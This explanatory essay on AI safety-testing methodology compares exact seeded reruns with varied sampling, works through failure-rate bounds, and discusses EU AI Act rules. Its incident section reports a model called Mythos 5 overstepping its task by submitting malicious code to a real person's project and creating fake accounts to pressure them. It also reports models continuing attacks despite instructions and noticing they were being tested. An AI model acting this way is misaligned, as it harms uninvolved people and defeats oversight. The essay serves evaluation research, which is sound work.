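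A proof that assumes one order of additions on a GPU must also model how the GPU's tensor cores round. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses an automated theorem prover to show that when a tensor core on a Volta GPU adds several numbers in one operation, their order doesn't affect the result, and the hardware keeps extra digits while adding. A proof that assumed rounding after every addition would therefore describe the wrong computation.

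*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) leaves this last step as a stated assumption. The system uses the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of networks and includes a bit-level model of FP32. Running that model is slow. One stage of a test took 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch. For faster runs the system can call GPU kernels, but users must then test or assume that the kernels agree with the model, including in their reduction order and determinism. A proof like *Vosti*'s could support the assumption of determinism, but someone would still have to show that the kernels round as the model does.

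## Does safety testing need identical reruns, or enough different ones?

Verifiers like Murray's handle only networks far smaller than a language model, so developers look for unsafe behavior in language models mostly by testing. A tester can repeat a run exactly or sample a fresh output from the same model. Software engineers tend to want exact repeats, while people who study model behavior tend to want fresh outputs.

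### What exact reruns are good for

A regression test checks that a change to a program hasn't broken anything. Suppose an engineer rewrites the code that manages the KV cache, which shouldn't change any output, and reruns 500 prompts that produce a harmful answer 10% of the time. On a deterministic server with the same seeds, a single changed bit in the outputs shows that the rewrite had an effect. With different seeds, the difference between the rates of harmful answers before and after the rewrite would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.9 percentage points, even if the rewrite changed nothing. A fault that raised the rate by two points could easily be mistaken for chance.

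Exact reruns save even more work when a failure is rare. Suppose a user reports a dangerous answer that the model gives once in a thousand draws. A developer with the seed and a deterministic server can reproduce it in one attempt. Without the seed, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer again, and might well dismiss the report after a few hundred harmless ones.

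After an incident, investigators can use a rerun to check the logs. If the recorded weights, software, prompt and seed reproduce the logged output bit for bit, a temporary hardware fault is an unlikely explanation. A persistent bug in the serving software would also produce the same output, so investigators would also need to run the request on software they trust.

Rerunning the same prompt with the same seed gives only weak evidence that a repair worked. If a developer retrains the model and the old seed now gives a harmless answer, the failure may now occur with other seeds instead, because a small change in the logits can change much of a long answer. To judge the repair, the developer needs to compare the failure rate across seeds before and after it.

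### Why one answer per prompt can mislead

Most people who use chatbots get sampled outputs. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, then refuses or complies accordingly. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) always picks "Sorry", so the model would get a perfect score however often the test was repeated, even though one user in ten would get the harmful answer.

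*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused requests, using five seeds at each temperature. A single test was 98.7% reliable under greedy decoding and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. Greedy tests don't cover the sampled answers that users get, so the higher figure isn't a reason to prefer them.

Even in the greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical responses across all five seeds for only 73.4% of prompts, although a seed should have no effect at temperature zero. Between 5 and 12% of the verdicts flipped, partly because the judge that classified the responses was inconsistent. Separating the model's variation from the judge's would take a deterministic model and a deterministic judge, so exact reruns are useful even in a study of variation.

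Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, make a much more sweeping case against enforced determinism. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over answers, and that insisting on one answer per prompt hides what matters about it. They report four kinds of harm:

- Models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrases and reordered versions.
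- Abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models under sampling were invisible when only greedy answers counted.
- Reasoning methods that compare several attempts lost accuracy when every attempt had to be the same.
- Rare dangerous answers showed up only across many samples and varied prompts. Determinism also made an attack repeatable once someone had found it.

Most of this is an argument against greedy decoding rather than determinism. Joshi and colleagues list the absence of sampling as a condition for bitwise determinism, but a server can sample with noise from a recorded seed and return the same bits whenever someone reuses that seed. A method that takes a vote over 40 reasoning attempts needs 40 different seeds, and it works just as well if each attempt is repeatable. Attackers gain little from determinism if the provider picks a new seed for every request.

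Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. They also want variation to come from the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise, and a deterministic server with varying seeds provides this. An ordinary server's accidental variation is a poor substitute for sampling because it mostly affects outputs when the top tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, the model that says "Sorry" 90% of the time would still refuse almost every time.

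The result about paraphrases is harder to address. Running one prompt with more seeds would never reveal it, so testers also have to vary the wording.

### Three hundred runs

Suppose a run ends in failure with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

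| Independent runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If a tester runs one prompt with one seed 300 times on a deterministic server, n is 1. The other 299 runs are evidence that the server is deterministic, but they add no information about how often the model fails, so the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 95%. If the tester uses 300 independent seeds and sees no failures, the bound falls to about 1%.

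Even 1% is a loose bound for a popular service, since it allows 10,000 failures in a million requests. A model that fails once in a thousand runs would pass all 300 about 74% of the time. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about three million runs.

The number of runs therefore matters a lot, but testers can do fewer by concentrating them where they are most informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a tool called optstop that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. A tester who instead stopped whenever the results looked good would tend to understate the failure rate.

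### Recording the seeds

A tester with a deterministic server can get both kinds of evidence from the same 300 runs. The tester draws 300 seeds, records them and runs the model once with each. The outputs vary as they would for users, so the 1% bound applies. Anyone with the same deployment configuration can also repeat any run exactly. A developer can therefore reproduce any failure immediately, and if every run passes, a sceptic can re-run a random sample to check the tester's honesty, as an auditor would with a provider.

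As in an audit of a provider, testers should fix the seeds in advance, for example as the numbers 1 to 300, so that nobody can publish only the best results.

To repeat a run exactly, a tester needs to record more than the seed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) makes this point about image generators, whose outputs can also depend on the batch. An agent's run depends on every reply from its tools, so the tester has to store the replies and feed them back during a rerun. If a language model grades the answers, the tester should record its configuration and seed too.

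If a provider moves to a different type of GPU, many of the 300 answers may change and stop being useful as references. The failure rate will usually be more stable, though Yuan and colleagues' results on short mathematics tests show that this isn't guaranteed.

Outsiders can seldom get exact reruns from a commercial service. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers offer no seed and that even an accepted seed doesn't guarantee the same output after infrastructure changes, so it relies on statistics from many runs. By late 2025, though, vLLM and SGLang both had deterministic modes that someone testing an open-weight model on their own server could use. For that case, Bjarnason and colleagues' claim that determinism is unachievable in practice is too strong.

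Some engineers no longer see a need for exact reruns. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), the software engineer Steven Sklar argues that a programming task needs an exact result, but that a model can take different steps to reach it each time. This works if a test of the finished program catches everything that matters, but not if the steps can do harm, as they did in one of AISI's own tests.

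### An incident that nobody could rerun

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 the cybersecurity challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it.

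Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is plausibly between about 10% and 36%.

Investigators could not repeat the run exactly because the websites involved had changed since July, and repeating it on the real internet would have meant attacking a real person again. They would also have learned little from an exact rerun, because they already had the transcript and wanted to know what information would have stopped the model.

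Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this by changing the model's situation and counting outcomes. When a long task produces more text than a model can process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying its tools' replies. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

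Once the summary contained about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 samples. With a further section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Those three cases show why the researchers needed different runs. At a rate of three in 25, a single run would have been harmless 88% of the time. An investigator who got a harmless run and repeated it exactly 25 times might have concluded that the instruction worked. But 25 runs is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 31%, so it shows that the instruction is unreliable but not how often it fails.

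Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs per scenario. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
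| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Mythos 5.1 is one run out of 300. With one run per scenario instead of three, the researchers would have had a two-in-three chance of missing that run. An exact rerun would be most useful in a case like this, because more sampling would rarely produce another example to study.

Opus 5.5 passed 300 runs, as in the worked example, but the runs weren't independent because each scenario was used for three of them. If those three always ended the same way, the test would amount to 100 independent runs, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 1%. The right figure is probably in between, and it applies only to scenarios like the ones tested.

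Running a test more times doesn't correct it if the model recognizes that it is a test. In their written reasoning, the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is also hard to interpret.

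### What to report

Coqueret and colleagues trace variation in model outputs to deliberate sampling, silent model updates, rounding and expert routing. Setting the temperature to zero, where a service allows it, removes only deliberate sampling. Reporting a single output therefore isn't enough, and readers would probably also need information about these sources of variation.

| Source of variation | Useful information |
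|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | Sampling settings, seeds, number of runs and spread of the results |
| Silent model updates | Date of each call and the model version that the service returned |
| Rounding | Number format, hardware, software versions and batch settings |
| Expert routing | Whether the model uses experts with limited capacity |

Customers of a hosted model can supply only part of this. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), for example, sent the same request 200 times to each of six services. It recorded the three-minute period of the calls, the model name requested, the model name returned, the server's address and every setting sent. It sent no temperature or seed and listed the providers' undisclosed defaults as unknown, so readers know not to assume a temperature.

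Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough computing power use random sampling, repeat the test several times, and report average accuracy and average answer length with error bars. They advise more repeats for small test sets. For researchers who can do only a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

*Eureka* (2024) recommends measuring nondeterminism in any evaluation by running the same questions several times with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. Readers can then see how much of the spread in a sampled test might come from the server. A safety report also needs to give the number of distinct scenarios. The Opus 5.5 result is more informative when described as "no failures in 100 scenarios, with three runs each" than as "no failures in 300 runs", although the latter sounds stronger.

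### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Its main provision on reliability, *Article 15* (published online by the European Commission), requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Consistency here applies to the level of performance, so a system could comply even if its wording varies, as long as its accuracy stays steady. A system would not comply if it gave the same wrong answer every time.

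Article 15 also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which implies that some inconsistencies will occur. It leaves measurement largely to future benchmarks and methods, which the Commission is to encourage. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, ties the appropriate level to a system's purpose and the state of the art. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions, so developers can't yet be sure what will count as consistent enough. The article starts to apply to the two groups of high-risk systems in December 2027 and August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

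Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how a system functioned, identify risks and monitor it after release. For remote biometric identification, the article lists minimum contents for the logs, including the time of each use, the reference database and the input that led to a match. The article doesn't mention seeds, batch sizes or kernel versions. A company could therefore comply with logs that show what its system did but lack the details needed to reproduce it.

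European aviation guidance also concentrates on performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a non-binding concept paper on machine learning systems that assist human operators or work alongside them. One of its main ideas is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in what a system learned from data, so that the system reaches a specified level of performance. Developers who convert a trained model to run on aircraft hardware are expected to check that its verified properties still hold. A converted model can round differently and still pass this check.

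Neither article of the AI Act requires bit-identical outputs, and learning assurance doesn't depend on them. Some aircraft systems may produce them anyway, because a computer that runs one fixed network on one type of hardware doesn't have to batch requests from other users.
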